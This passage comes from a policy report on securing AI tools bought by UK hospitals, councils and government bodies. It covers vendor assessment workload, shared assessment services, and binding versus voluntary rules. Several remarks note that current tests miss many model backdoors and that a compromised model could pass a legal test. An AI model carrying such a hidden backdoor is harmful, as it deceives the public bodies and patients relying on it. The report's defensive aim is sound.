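The survey did not include hospitals or councils, so these results are only indirect evidence about public bodies. They may be more useful as evidence about vendors, which are businesses. Most UK businesses are small and do not sell software, so the figures for AI vendors are presumably higher. Still, a hospital should not assume that a small vendor has an incident plan just because every guidance document recommends one.

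There is better evidence for central government. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that independent reviews of 58 critical government IT systems had found significant gaps in their cyber resilience. The reviews were part of GovAssure, a continuing scheme that covers the government's most critical systems. The National Audit Office also found that a third of government cyber security posts in 2023–24 were vacant or filled by temporary staff. A small council is likely to have fewer specialists than a department, and may have nobody checking its AI tools.

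In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits old weaknesses. It called for urgent investment.

The number of tasks is also large for a small team. NCSC-IE counts 72 actions in the ETSI principles, and the American guide has 69 questions for vendors. If a hospital asked all 69 about 20 AI products and spent five minutes on each answer, it would need 115 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time. If 200 hospitals each did this for the same 20 products, they would spend 23,000 hours in total, roughly a year's work for 14 people. One central team could assess the products in 115 hours and share the results.

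The number of products and the time per answer are invented, and small hospitals can use a shorter set of questions from the guide. But sharing would save about the same proportion of time with the shorter set. Each hospital would still have to check its own permissions, local settings and fallback, because these differ between sites.

In one of the Irish examples, a department gives its roughly 500 staff an AI assistant that they use through a web browser. The assistant sees only what staff type or upload, so the department does not need to defend a whole AI system. It requires secure login and training, checks the vendor's security certificates, and runs a four-week pilot. Once a month, someone reviews the logs and confirms that no update has switched off the setting that stops the vendor from training on the department's data.

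Most councils could probably manage that. They could also keep a list of AI products with an owner and an emergency contact for each, limit what every product can access, and test the off switch once a year. They are much less likely to be able to test a model for backdoors, verify its training data or monitor it overnight. The joint guidance covers most of this specialist work, but it is intended for large organisations and governments.

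The UK government's cyber security centre for government organisations, based in the tax authority HMRC, already advises on supply chain security for new and existing contracts. A similar service for hospitals and councils, with the power to question AI vendors on behalf of all of them, would probably achieve more than another guidance document.

### Binding rules or voluntary guidance

The strongest reason for binding rules is that vendors hold most of the information buyers need. A hospital can follow every recommendation on keeping an inventory and still not know which model a product uses if the vendor will not say. Large customers can insist on an answer, but a small council usually cannot. A law would give both the same right to the information.

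Rules would also protect careful vendors from cheaper competitors. Rebuilding machines, keeping logs and staffing a phone line at night cost money. If these measures are optional and buyers choose mainly on price, a vendor that skips them can win the contract. The UK government's supply chain guidance tells buyers not to treat an insecure contract as good value, but a council with a tight budget may struggle to follow this advice.

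Support for voluntary rules does not show that organisations follow them. In DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, 80% of the 123 respondents supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a standard. Most respondents were organisations that had chosen to take part, and they could support the code without committing to follow it. The low figures in the breaches survey come from a much broader group and describe what organisations do.

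But advice can change much faster than law. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners revised the joint guidance within five months, while the EU has had to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A law that required a particular backdoor test could become outdated before it took effect. Because current tests miss many backdoors, a legal pass mark could also persuade buyers that a compromised model was safe.

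Binding rules can also exclude small suppliers, which may not be able to afford the compliance departments that large vendors have. If only a few large vendors remained, more hospitals would depend on the same models. The UK government tells its buyers to keep security demands proportionate so that small firms can still compete. Rules for buyers can also be hard to meet, since a legal duty to monitor AI around the clock would not give a rural hospital the staff to do it.

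UK ministers may soon be able to restrict risky technology providers under late amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026). This power could keep out a distrusted supplier, but it would not require trusted suppliers to give hospitals their component lists.

The objections to binding rules are much stronger for testing than for record-keeping and disclosure. It makes sense to leave the choice of backdoor test to guidance. Governments could require every vendor that sells AI to public bodies to warn customers within 24 hours, keep logs and tell customers which model version they are using, with simpler paperwork for small firms. It is easy to check whether vendors meet these duties, which will not go out of date when the technology changes. For buyers, binding rules could cover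 only a product list, a named person who can disconnect each tool, and a tested fallback.
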